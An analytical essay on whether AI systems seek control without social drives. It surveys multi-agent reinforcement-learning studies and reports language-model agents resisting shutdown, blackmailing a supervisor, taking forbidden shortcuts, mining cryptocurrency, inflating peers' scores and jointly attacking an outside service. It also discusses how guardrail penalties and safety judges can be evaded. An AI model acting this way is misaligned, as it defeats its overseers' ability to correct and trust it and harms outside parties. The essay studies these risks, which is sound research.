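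Jacob Stavrianos, in a project that Turner supervised, proved a related result for constant-sum games, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same total. He defines a player's power as the most it could expect to earn, averaged over its possible goals, given how the others are playing. Suppose two beginners play rock-paper-scissors, where a win is worth 1 and a loss −1. If both always play rock, each has a power of 1 because it could win every time by switching to paper, so their total power is 2. If both choose at random, neither can expect more than 0 whatever it does, so the total is 0.

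Stavrianos proves that total power in such a game is lowest when every player is responding as well as possible to the others. When players play badly, they can exploit each other's mistakes, so all of them can have a lot of power at once. As they improve, the mistakes disappear, and one player can gain power only if another loses it.

This makes it plausible that conflict intensifies as agents become more capable. But the total reward in a constant-sum game is fixed, so one player can gain only if others lose. The theorem therefore assumes a conflict of goals and doesn't explain where it comes from. Stavrianos suspects that players with identical rewards could all have as much power as each would in its best case.

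### Two agents with unrelated goals

Between those extremes are agents whose goals have nothing to do with each other. Edouard Harris and Simon Suo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence: scale and physical interactions*, studied this case by adapting POWER to two agents, H (for human) and A (for AI), that move around a grid. H first learns the best policy for a randomly chosen goal. Harris and Suo then freeze that policy and let A learn the best response to it for a random goal of its own. This represents an AI that learns so much faster than people that they seem to stand still. They repeat the procedure for many pairs of goals and work out how well each agent does on average from each starting position:

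POWER_H(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V_H(s, γ) − R_H(s)]

Here s gives the positions of both agents, and R_H(s) is H's reward for those positions. V_H is the total discounted reward H collects when it follows its frozen policy and A follows its new one. E is the average over pairs of goals. A's POWER has the same form, with A's rewards in place of H's.

A small example shows how one agent can lose when the other gains. A person chooses the kitchen or the office, a robot chooses the hall or the garden, and both stay there for the day. Each of the four combinations has a random reward between 0 and 1 for the person, and a separate random reward for the robot.

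If the robot is stuck in the hall, the person picks the better of two rewards, which averages 2/3. If the robot can go to either place, and the person learned what to do while the robot was still moving at random, the person's best option is the room with the higher average reward across the robot's two places. That choice yields 37/60 on average.

| | Robot stuck in the hall | Robot free to choose |
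|---|---|---|
| Person's POWER | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Robot's POWER | 0.50 | 0.67 |

The person loses POWER because their reward depends partly on where the robot is, and the robot now decides that. The robot takes nothing from the person and doesn't aim to harm them. If the person cared only about their own room, their POWER would be 0.67 in both columns.

In the grids, too, each combination of positions has its own reward, so even agents with unrelated goals usually care where the other one is. "Unrelated" means only that we can't infer anything about one agent's rewards from the other's. Giving each combination its own reward is a substantial assumption, and it helps explain why the agents' interests conflicted before they could physically affect each other.

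The main experiment used a maze with 31 cells, which gives 961 combinations of positions. For one position of H, its POWER was 0.680 when A stood in a corridor and 0.653 when A stood at a junction with more ways to go. Harris and Suo then calculated the correlation between the two agents' POWER across all combinations. A negative number means that positions which are good for one agent tend to be bad for the other:

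| | Agents can share a cell | Agents block each other |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

Letting the agents block each other reduced the conflict between short-sighted agents. Each had less room to move when they stood side by side, so both did better apart. For far-sighted agents, blocking made the conflict worse. A had the most POWER where it could trap H in a dead-end corridor. This advantage appeared fairly suddenly once γ rose above about 0.9, because a less patient agent gains little from a trap whose benefits come later.

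Trapping another agent in a corridor is clearly control over others, even though A's goals included no wish to dominate. But H kept following a policy it had learned before A became a threat, so it never learned to stay out of the dead end. We also can't infer from a position's high POWER how often an agent with one particular goal would go there.

### Learning to disable a rival

In the models so far, somebody calculates the best policy. In 2017, researchers at DeepMind began testing whether agents would find it for themselves. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, put two agents in a simple video game called Gathering. An agent earns a reward of 1 for each apple it collects, and each apple grows back after a fixed time. Each agent can also fire a beam. Two hits remove the other agent from the game for a while, but neither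 agent gains or loses any reward for the hit itself.

Each agent learned from its own rewards with a small neural network and treated the other agent as part of its surroundings. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired often if apples grew back slowly or if a hit removed the rival for a long time. They fired much less where apples were plentiful and hits had only a brief effect. These differences appeared early in training, and later changes in the firing rate were nearly always increases.

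Suppose one apple appears every ten steps and two agents normally share the apples equally. If a hit removes the rival for 25 steps, 2.5 apples appear in that time, and the shooter gets all of them instead of half. That gains it 1.25 apples, which would normally take 25 steps to collect, so firing is worthwhile if aiming takes less time than that. If apples appear faster than one agent can pick them, removing the rival gains the shooter nothing. This is the upper threshold of abundance above which ecologists expect animals to stop defending food. Leibo and colleagues found it in their agents too, as even patient ones didn't learn to attack when apples were very abundant.

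Otherwise, patient agents attacked more, because an attacker gets the apples only after the rival has gone. An apple 25 steps away counts for 78 percent of its value when the discount factor γ is 0.99, but 7 percent when it is 0.9.

Leibo and colleagues also matched aggressive agents, trained under scarcity, against peaceful ones, trained under plenty. Two aggressive agents took turns removing each other, so each had some time alone with the apples, which a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never got. In most cases that posed a dilemma, each agent did better by attacking, whether or not the other attacked, although both would have done better if neither had. The risk of injury makes some animals give way in the Hawk-Dove game, but an agent hit in Gathering is only removed for a short time, so agents there lack that reason for restraint.

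Agents with larger networks were more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack, a hunting game in which two wolves earn more if both are near the prey when one catches it. Hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples, and hunting together is harder than hunting alone. Larger networks seem to help agents learn whichever difficult behaviour is rewarded, rather than making them more aggressive in general. Wolfpack also shows that agents can learn to cooperate without liking each other, just as they can learn to attack without hostility.

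The designers supplied the beam, and without it an agent could compete only by reaching the apples first. But the reason to fire it at another agent came from the shortage of apples and from each agent earning rewards only for the apples it collected.

### A shared stock that can run out

Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, used a similar game with twelve agents and a more fragile supply of apples. The chance that an apple grows back depends on how many others remain within two squares:

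| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| 1 or 2 | 1% |
| 3 or 4 | 5% |
| More than 4 | 10% |

If agents strip an area completely, nothing grows there again until the game restarts after 1,000 steps. An agent alone on a small map learned to leave enough apples for the supply to last. It had a reason to, since no other agent would take what it left.

Twelve agents playing together went through three stages. For about 900 games they wandered around, found plenty of apples and learned not to waste time firing. Then they became so good at harvesting that they stripped the map about halfway through each game, and at the worst point they collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random. After about 1,500 games, they discovered that when apples were scarce they could fire at a competitor to remove it for 25 steps and take the apples it would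 have eaten. They gradually began doing this when apples were less scarce too.

As the fighting spread, the harvest recovered and slightly exceeded its original level. Agents that were out of the game couldn't pick apples, so more were left to grow back. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, agents often used up the apples before the game ended. Aggression therefore conserved the apples in this game, although no agent was trying to save them for the others.

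The outcome depends on how the resource regrows. In the game Gathering, apples return on a timer, so removing a rival doesn't affect the supply. Researchers still use this game. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), which has language models write the agents' policies, describes attacks in it as wasting time and reducing total welfare.

Even in the game with twelve agents, they fought more than was good for the group. Late in training, an agent did better by using the beam, however many others used it. The only stable outcome was therefore for all twelve to use it, but average harvests were highest when only five did.

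To see whether an agent would claim a territory, Perolat and colleagues ran a version in which only one of the twelve could fire. That agent drove the others out of part of the map and harvested it sustainably. It covered less ground than the others but collected more apples, while they mostly depleted the rest of the map. The designers had given it alone the power to exclude others, so the result doesn't show that agents with equal abilities would divide the land this way.

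In another experiment, all twelve agents could fire, and Perolat and colleagues changed the walls instead. When each patch of apples had a single entrance, the first agent to learn to keep others out took most of the apples for a long time. The others eventually caught up if the patches were equally rich, but never did if one patch was richer. When there were extra entrances or no walls, the first to learn gained no such lead. The learning rule and the reward were the same on every map, so the lasting inequality came from how easily an agent could defend a patch.

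### Rank without a wish for rank

LeCun mostly talks about dominance, which is different from excluding others from a patch. *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Rachum et al., 2024) reported that populations of learning agents formed dominance hierarchies, enforced them and passed them on to new populations, although nobody had programmed a hierarchy or rewarded the agents for rank.

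The Hawk-Dove game shows how this is possible. In the earlier version, the resource is worth 2 and an injury is worth −10. If the same two agents meet repeatedly, and one always fights while the other always gives way, the first gets 2 each time and the second gets 0. If the second began to fight, it would average −4, and if the first began to share, it would get only 1. Neither gains by changing its behaviour alone, so the arrangement lasts. It would be just as stable with the roles reversed, so an early accident could decide which agent keeps getting the resource.

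An agent can therefore hold a rank without wanting one, but only if it meets the same rivals repeatedly and can tell them apart. If agents met only strangers who looked alike, they could still fight or give way, but no two individuals could form a lasting relation. Designers who want to prevent such hierarchies might do better to look at which agents meet each other than at whether the agents care about status.

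Perolat's agents probably lacked the ability to recognise individuals, which dominance requires. Each agent saw itself as blue and every other agent as red, so nothing in the picture distinguished one rival from another. An agent could defend a patch against all the others, much as Boyden's hummingbird defended its bushes, but it could hardly learn that one particular neighbour always gives way.

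### In what sense were these agents social?

The agents in Gathering and in the twelve-player game had no social drives. They were rewarded only for apples, so other agents mattered only by affecting how many they got. They also had no evolutionary history and began by acting at random. LeCun's claim that machines will not try to dominate unless somebody hardwires the desire is therefore too strong if "dominate" includes driving others away by force. Boudry's expectation that machines that never evolved will be harmless by default is also too strong, at least for agents that learn from rewards for their own success.

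It is harder to say whether the agents lived in groups. The designers put them on the same map and gave them no way to leave, but the agents had no reason to seek company. The one that guarded its own territory behaved more like a red squirrel than a member of a troop. All the agents on the shared map clearly had rewards that depended on what others did. The agent alone on its map still managed its apples carefully, but it had nobody to exclude.

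The agents were also designed to be selfish, since each was rewarded only for the apples it collected itself. If all twelve had shared one total, none would have had a reason to take apples from the rest. Some might still have learned to fire the beam, because apples lasted longer in groups that had it. Agents with a common goal may therefore still have reasons to control each other, even without rivalry.

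LeCun could fairly reply that the designers gave the agents a weapon and no penalty for using it. In Cleanup, which *Beyond Scalar Rewards* also uses, an agent loses as much reward for firing the penalty beam as it gains from an apple. With a similar penalty in Gathering, the two hits in the earlier example would lose the agent 2 apples' worth of reward and gain it only 1.25, so it would do better not to fire. If the rival stayed away for 100 steps instead of 25, the gain would be 5 apples, and the agent would do better to fire despite the penalty.

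## Whether language-model agents seek control without rivals

The simulated learners that fired at rivals over apples began by acting at random and learned only from rewards. By contrast, developers build a language-model agent by first training a model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people. They then train the model to follow instructions and complete tasks, and give it tools, such as a program that runs commands on a computer.

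The first stage makes these agents a poor test of non-social AI. People write about ambition, loyalty, revenge and the fear of death, and about machines that fight anyone who tries to switch them off. A model that predicts such text well has learned how people and fictional machines behave. Even when it has no contact with other agents, it may still have something like social drives, or at least a habit of acting as if it had them.

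Control-seeking evidently doesn't require a rival to be present, because some language-model agents have taken access or resources that nobody offered them when no other agent was competing with them. It is harder to explain why they did so.

### Alone on a task

*Let It Flow* (2025) reports that ROME, an open-source agent for programming and similar work, opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer during training and used processors meant for training to mine cryptocurrency. No prompt had asked for this, and the tasks didn't require it. When a firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers, ROME's Alibaba-affiliated developers first suspected a configuration error or an outside intruder. But the violations recurred over several training runs, and their timing matched episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code.

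ROME had no rival in these episodes, though its mining left less computing power for its developers. The developers call the behaviour an instrumental side effect of training. But the mining was instrumental only if ROME had some use for the proceeds, and they don't describe one. ROME may have copied what some people do with spare processors, or come across mining while trying out commands. The developers don't report how often the mining happened.

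*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) reports a controlled test in which ten models attempted seven tasks of the kind a remote office worker might do. Each task had an official route and a shortcut, such as moving credits from another team's budget without approval or disabling the controls that were about to end a job. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 percent. Two of Google's Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it.

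The team ran each version of the setting 210 times, which makes it possible to see what changed the agents' behaviour:

| Setting | Runs in which the agent took the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route open | 1.9% |
| The same, with success described as critical | 1.9% |
| The same as the first, with vague rules | 6.7% |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 17.6% |
| Shortcut allowed and useful | 8.1% |
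| Shortcut allowed but useless | 0.5% |

Blocking the official route made a large difference, but telling the agents that success was critical made none. The last two rows are the best evidence that usefulness matters, because only the usefulness of the shortcut changed between them. However, the rules allowed the shortcut in both, so the comparison doesn't show that agents break rules more often when doing so is useful. Blocking the official route comes closer to testing that, and even then the agents refrained in more than four runs out of five. In one task, the model GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team to cover a shortfall, while GPT-5.5 reported the same shortfall and left the task unfinished.

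In a small follow-up, the two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs with a blocked route. Reminding them of the policy reduced this to 4 of 18, as did giving them an official way to report being stuck. Some of the rule-breaking may therefore have happened because the models had no acceptable way to stop.

Claude models have also gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to other organisations. Anthropic identified four such incidents, three of them through a scan of about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* dates the fourth to January 2026 and reports that Anthropic is most concerned about reckless behaviour by Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 had rated another model, Claude Fable 5, as posing very low alignment risk six days before the company disclosed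 the first three incidents. The concern and the low rating could both be right if such behaviour is rare but serious. Cybersecurity evaluations typically ask a model to break into something, so these incidents may be better evidence about agents that ignore the limits of a task than about agents that want control.

### Alone and facing shutdown

In 2025, Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, reported that some models resist being switched off. In the experiment, described in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026), Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model was told that requesting the next problem would shut it down. The three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) bypassed the shutdown and answered further problems in 88 to 95 percent of runs.

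An instruction to allow shutdown reduced the rate of resistance to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over all other instructions reduced its rate to 2 percent. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that Grok 4's rate instead rose from 93 to 97 percent under stricter instructions. Palisade varied the wording and placement of the instructions, which may explain the difference. If so, Grok 4 was extremely sensitive to details that would hardly matter to a person who understood the request.

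Google DeepMind researchers then built a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which they describe in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*. They counted the model as complying only if its very next action was the one that triggered the shutdown. They ran each condition 1,000 times:

| Condition | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to comply | 84% |
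| Instruction that shutdown has priority over the task | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shutdown only after the model has finished the problems | 100% |

The 7 percent figure overstates Gemini's resistance, since trying to submit its answers early counted as a failure to comply. The clearer instruction both gave shutdown priority and told the model to keep asking for problems, because the model had sometimes interpreted accepting shutdown to mean taking no further action. With the same wording, o3 and o4-mini each complied in all 500 runs. Gemini complied in all 1,000 runs, so its true rate of resistance in that setting is probably below 0.3 percent.

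If Gemini had valued its survival for its own sake, we would expect the threat of replacement to affect its behavior, and some resistance even after it had finished the maths. The results look more like what LeCun said about the coffee robot, that it has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee. But Gemini often suspected a test. In 89 percent of the runs where it was told to comply but didn't, it wondered whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge.

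Google DeepMind concludes that unclear instructions caused the models' resistance to shutdown. One commenter on the post argued instead that the models had worked out that shutdown would stop them from finishing their task, and that clear instructions merely outweighed this reasoning. A reply, apparently from one of the researchers, accepted that models reason this way about a particular task but saw no evidence of a general tendency to preserve themselves. Even task-specific self-preservation bears on whether control-seeking requires sociality, because an agent that blocks its own shutdown to finish some maths is seeking control without any rival.

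Thorstad also describes an Anthropic experiment in which Claude 4 read fictional emails from which it could infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. It tried to control what the supervisor did even though the two weren't competing for anything. However, Claude could have learned this plot from thrillers.

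### Among other agents

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put language models in a simulated world where agents use energy as they act and die when they run out. An agent can gather energy, give it away, reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy. The prompts listed these actions and warned of death but gave the agents no goal. When energy was plentiful, agents shared it and reproduced, though GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes attacked as well.

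To test extreme scarcity, Masumori and Ikegami placed two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and nothing to gather. Staying still used one unit per step, so an agent could roughly double its remaining time by killing the other.

| Model | Attacked | Shared |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 83.3% |
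| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% |

Scarcity therefore didn't make language models aggressive in general. Five of the eight never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku usually gave energy away, although it had the same reason to attack as GPT-4o. The economics of defending a resource can't explain this difference, since the resource was the same for every model. How each company trained its models probably matters a good deal.

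When the prompt described the agent as a player in a simulation game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7 percent. Masumori and Ikegami think this may mean that its aggression without that description came from a genuine survival instinct. The evidence for this is weak. Every reported percentage is a multiple of one-sixth, which suggests six trials per condition, so GPT-4o probably attacked in five trials without the description and one with it. If the description had no effect, a difference at least that large would still arise by chance about 8 percent of the time.

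They also sent single agents to fetch treasure. GPT-4o always complied when the path was safe, but in only a third of trials when the path crossed lethal poison. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied, but they made only about half as much progress as on the safe path, probably because the poison killed them. An agent may have held back only because the poison would have killed it before it reached the treasure.

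#### Protecting other models

In 2026, researchers at the University of California reported that models sometimes protect other models from shutdown, a behavior the researchers call peer-preservation. According to Fortune (2026), models in the experiments gave failing peers inflated scores, interfered with shutdown settings, or copied a peer to another server, though the prompts never mentioned protecting the peer. The models did this more when they had a record of working well with the peer.

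Yang, in *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, tested whether the presence of a peer also changes how a model treats its own shutdown. When GPT-4o evaluated itself, it acted to preserve itself in 1 percent of runs with no mention of a peer and in 43 percent with a peer present. Gemini 3 Flash's rate rose from 2 to 83 percent. Not every model behaved this way, and some complied fully.

Having a peer present doesn't obviously make a model's own survival more useful for its task, so the social cue seems to have mattered in itself. The researchers who discovered peer-preservation told Fortune (2026) that models may have learned it from human writing, may have a general aversion to harming other agents, or perhaps feel "something resembling AI solidarity". The last suggestion looks doubtful because, when others repeated the experiment with a human employee who faced dismissal, models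 protected the human about as much as they protected an AI.

#### The Hugging Face incident

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were supposed to be working alone. OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks in which an agent must exploit a flaw in a program to obtain a hidden code. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that many agents, usually ones with impossible tasks, looked for ways to cheat and noticed one another in the process. About 1,200 agents then shared an unauthorised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

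According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those tasks, about a fifth of the set, made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Most agents had already got the right code by cheating, but they believed that the scorer would also check how they had found it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the scorer. The scorer made no such check, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

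The agents had little reason to treat each other as rivals, because one agent's success took nothing from another. Some got in each other's way, as when one group's traffic blocked another group's work and the first group ignored requests to pause. But they mostly cooperated. One agent handed out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and others waited when a coordinator asked them to. The agents were already looking for unauthorised access before they had contact with each other, and that contact made the search far more effective.

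LeCun's remark that the agents did as they were asked is roughly true of their aim, but Wijk and colleagues found that the agents realised the attack was out of scope and unethical. They joined it because they thought it would be broadly useful and were inclined to help their peers. Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group after others pressed them to. An agent that cared only about its own score would have had little reason to agree, unless it had already given up on its task.

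### Three explanations

These results have at least three possible explanations. A model may be imitating people, or the machines that people write about. It may have misread its instructions and believe that its user wants the task finished at any price. Or it may be reasoning from ends to means, as the coffee robot does, and seek control because control helps with the task. The three make different predictions about what happens when researchers change the setting:

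| Change | Imitating people | Misread instructions | Means-end reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control no longer helps with the task | Continues | Mostly stops | Stops |
| The agent clearly understands that control is forbidden | May continue | Stops | Continues if the task matters more to the agent than the rule |
| A friendly peer appears | Changes | No change | No change unless the peer affects the task |
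| The prompt calls the situation a game | Changes | May change | No change if the task stays the same |

The shutdown experiments count most clearly against the idea that models imitate a human fear of death, at least in that setting. The results fit well with models misreading their instructions, but they also fit means-end reasoning in an agent that gives more weight to a clear instruction than to the task.

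Misreading is a less convincing explanation in *Instrumental Choices*. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found evidence that the agent deliberately took a shortcut to complete the task in 83 of the 86 cases. In 74 of these the agent had tried the official route first, and in 69 it had opened the relevant rules before acting. An agent that tries the permitted route, finds it blocked and then takes a forbidden one behaves much as means-end reasoning predicts. However, opening a document doesn't prove that an agent understood it, and vague rules did make shortcuts more common.

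Imitation best explains why peers matter so much. It may also explain GPT-4o's response to the word "game" and ROME's mining, which did not appear to help with its task.

Training complicates all three explanations. If reinforcement learning generally strengthened means-end reasoning about control, such reasoning should become more common during training. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, tested this on OLMo-3, an open model whose developers released copies from many stages of training. They gave each copy the same 76 prompts and counted answers that expressed ideas such as avoiding shutdown or hiding unwanted behaviour. The share rose from 25.0 percent before training on human or AI preferences to 38.2 percent after it. It peaked at 46.1 percent early in reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, then fell to 11.8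 percent by the end.

This is evidence against a steady rise, but it concerns what a model writes, not what it does. The two AI judges that scored the answers agreed on only 55 percent of them at the peak. The team also cut off answers at 1,024 tokens (roughly, pieces of words), which may have hidden some plans if the model learned to reason longer. OpenAI observed the opposite trend in behaviour. Over a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack, attempts to probe forbidden parts of the system and unauthorised communication between agents both became more common. Training had rewarded some of the cheating, and OpenAI believes the communication spread from tasks in which agents were allowed to work together.

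An agent can therefore seek access partly out of habit, because similar behaviour earned rewards before. The habit would have begun as a means to an end but could continue in situations where it is useless. This could explain some of the persistence at Hugging Face without reference to human text.

### An experiment that could separate them

No experiment so far has varied usefulness, understanding and social learning together. To do so, researchers could train two models of similar ability, one on ordinary text and one on filtered text. The filtered text would leave out stories about rebellious machines and as much as possible about people's motives, relationships and conflicts. Both models would then get the same training on tasks, with no other agents involved.

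Each model would work alone on tasks with a forbidden way to gain extra access. The access would be equally easy to get in every task but useful in only half of them. Before each run, the researchers would check that the model could state the rule and what it should do if it got stuck. They would then repeat the runs in the presence of a peer that had no effect on the task.

If misread instructions are the main cause, control-seeking should nearly disappear in runs where the model passed the check. If imitation is the main cause, the model trained on filtered text should seek much less control than the other model, and the presence of a peer should affect it less. If means-end reasoning is the main cause, both models should take the access more often when it helps, whether or not a peer is present. If the causes are mixed, the filtered model should still take useful access more often than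 useless access, but by a smaller margin.

The experiment would have to be large. If agents took useful access in 2 percent of runs and useless access in 0.5 percent, researchers would need about 860 runs in each condition for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. *Instrumental Choices* had 210. Filtering human motives out of the training text would be harder still, because people wrote the programs and manuals as well as the novels. A model that had never read about human motives also might not understand a request well enough to do the task.

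## Whether making an AI non-social would remove control-seeking

Engineers could make an AI non-social by filtering human motives out of its training text, leaving out social drives, training it where it never meets other agents, or isolating it after training. Each change removes a different cause of control-seeking and leaves others in place.

| Change | Cause it removes | Cause it leaves | Main cost | Who is trying it |
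|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out social drives | Wanting rank or revenge for its own sake | Control that helps with the task | Sympathy and pride as restraints | Nobody fully; LeCun would leave out only the drive to dominate |
| Train without other agents | Learned habits of fighting or teaming up | Reasons to block an off switch or gather resources | No practice in cooperating | Many researchers, mostly for convenience |
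| Train without human text | Imitation of ambitious people and rebellious machines | Whatever earns rewards in training | Knowledge, and a grasp of what people mean | LeCun's AMI Labs in part, to make AI more capable |
| Deploy in isolation | Opportunities to take control outside | The reason to get out | Most work that involves the outside world | Developers, during risky tests |

### Social drives and solitary training

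Removing every social drive from an AI would also remove any craving for rank and, as Byrnes warns, the feelings that restrain most people. It would not change Russell's coffee robot, which has no social drives.

Developers currently train language models in a way that tends to make them more social. Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who runs the AI safety non-profit LawZero, explains in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* that developers reward models for behaviour that human raters approve of. The resulting system acts somewhat as if it wanted approval, which it can get by flattering the raters or withholding information from them. Dropping this stage of training would remove one reason for a model to hide what it is doing. But developers also use it to teach models to refuse harmful requests, so they would need another way to do that.

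An agent that trains alone can't learn to drive rivals away from apples or to hunt in a pair. Leaving out the training tasks in which OpenAI's agents could work together might have made the attack on Hugging Face harder to organise. Still, Bengio expects agents that seek rewards to coordinate whenever their goals overlap, because it helps them reach those goals. If he is right, capable agents could work this out the first time they met.

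Training agents alone is simpler, and researchers have long done it on games such as *Montezuma's Revenge*, but it doesn't make the agents indifferent to an off switch. The robot in Russell's model isn't indifferent to one, even though it is the only learner and the person who might switch it off is just part of its surroundings.

### Training without human text

Bengio traces self-preserving behaviour to two sources, reinforcement learning and the imitation of human writing. Training without human text would remove only the second source. The agents that learned to fire at each other over apples were trained without any human text.

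Training models without human text would have a major drawback, because they get most of their knowledge of the world from it. LeCun hopes to get much of that knowledge from video instead, though his aim is to make AI more capable, not safer. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that training on text alone will never lead to human-level intelligence. V-JEPA 2, a Meta video model described in *AMI not AGI?* (2025), learned to plan a robot's movements from less than 62 hours of robot video. But it had first learned from more than a million hours of internet video, much of which presumably shows people.

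How the system uses video may matter more than whether people appear in it. LeCun's design uses video to learn to predict what will happen next, and takes its goals from a separate objective. Such a system could learn from a film that people fight over money without acquiring any reason to do so itself. A language model that learns to write as people do doesn't have this separation between prediction and goals.

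Another possibility is to let a model generate its own training material. IBTimes UK's *David Li's AI Experiment Let the Model Choose What to Explore* (2026) reports that a model from Induction Labs, trained on experience it had discovered itself, outperformed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of working in a computer terminal. Such training gives a model fewer human examples to copy, but exploring is also a good way to learn that extra access is useful. ROME may have come across cryptocurrency mining this way.

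### Keeping the agent in isolation

Some of LeCun's opponents support his complaint about badly designed sandboxes. Kervin (2026), in *Scientists want tighter controls after AI containment failures*, reports that Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and more than 400 colleagues want developers to keep models that can hack disconnected from the internet by default. People can support this measure while disagreeing about why an agent would try to escape.

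Isolating an agent removes its opportunity to seek control but not its reason to, so it may still look for a way out, as OpenAI's agent did. More effective isolation also makes the agent less useful. For example, a coffee robot in a sealed room can't bring anyone coffee. If people read an isolated system's answers, the system still affects the world through their decisions.

### LeCun's safeguards

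LeCun doesn't rely on making machines non-social. In the 2019 *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, he listed five reasons why a badly designed machine would not become a catastrophe:

1. The robot's reason to survive ends with its task. Once it has brought the coffee, anyone can turn it off.
2. Engineers can put safeguard terms in the objective, so that harmful behaviour lowers the machine's score.
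3. They can add new terms later, when the machine does something nobody foresaw.
4. Even a superintelligent machine is vulnerable to physical attack. A virus is far less intelligent than a person and can still kill one.
5. A second machine, built only to stop the first, would win if it had similar computing power, because specialised machines beat general ones.

He later added that part of the objective should be trainable, so that a machine's handlers could teach it to behave without reprogramming it. He also compared the machines in the fifth point to police with jurisdiction only over other AI systems.

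In slides from a talk, LeCun (2023) shows how the safeguard terms would work. The machine uses a model of the world to predict the results of each possible series of actions, then chooses the series with the lowest total cost. Guardrail costs apply to every predicted step, not only to the result. So a robot that planned to block its switch and unblock it before delivering the coffee would still incur the cost for the steps during which the switch was blocked.

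In the debate, Bengio worried that future systems might be intelligent enough to foil people's attempts to set their objectives. LeCun answered that people could build equally powerful AI systems to set the objectives, much as one network judges another's output in a common method for generating images. Bengio replied that such judges tend to be biased, and a network trained against a fixed judge ends up producing only one kind of output. Similarly, an agent trained against a fixed safety judge might settle on behavior that the judge wrongly rates as safe.

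### How large the penalty has to be

The coffee robot shows what a safeguard term can do. It blocks its switch when it loses less by doing so than pR, the chance of a switch-off times the worth of the task. Engineers can add a penalty k to that loss. If blocking takes no other effort, the robot leaves the switch alone only while:

k > pR

| Situation | p | R | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
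| An ordinary errand | 1% | 1 | 0.01 |
| The robot has just scalded someone | 50% | 1 | 0.5 |
| Somebody is reaching for the switch | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| A thousand errands with one combined reward | 1% | 1,000 | 10 |

A penalty of 0.05 looks more than large enough for an ordinary errand, but it fails in the other three situations. It fails after the accident because people are more likely to use the switch, so a fixed penalty can stop working when they need it.

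LeCun has a good answer to this. Since p can't be more than 1, any penalty greater than R is large enough, however likely a switch-off is. Engineers can set such a penalty if they know the most that the task could be worth, but not if the goal is to make as much money as possible, because R then has no upper limit.

The guardrail also depends on how blocking is defined. If the definition leaves out a trolley parked in front of the switch, the penalty for parking one there is zero, whatever k is. A machine that searches for the best-scoring plan will tend to find such gaps.

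Correcting the objective later raises the same problem. Suppose people want to change the robot's goal from fetching coffee to cleaning floors. This change would stop the robot from fetching coffee just as a switch-off would, so its current objective gives it the same reason to prevent either one. The engineers therefore need a second penalty, for interfering with corrections, and they have to design it correctly before they first need to make a correction.

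### Russell's reply

Francesca Rossi, another participant in the debate, shared LeCun's surprise that anyone would leave out such safeguards, and asked why people would build machines that didn't share our values. Russell answered that this is "what we are doing, all the time". Engineers normally assume the objective is fixed and known, then build a machine to optimise it. His examples included social media systems that maximised clicks and a photo-labelling system that minimised the total number of errors, as if all errors were equally bad.

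One of those systems was Facebook's, before the company corrected it. Russell said the platform isn't especially intelligent but is very powerful because it reaches billions of people for hours every day. It also belongs to a for-profit company, so outsiders can't simply switch it off.

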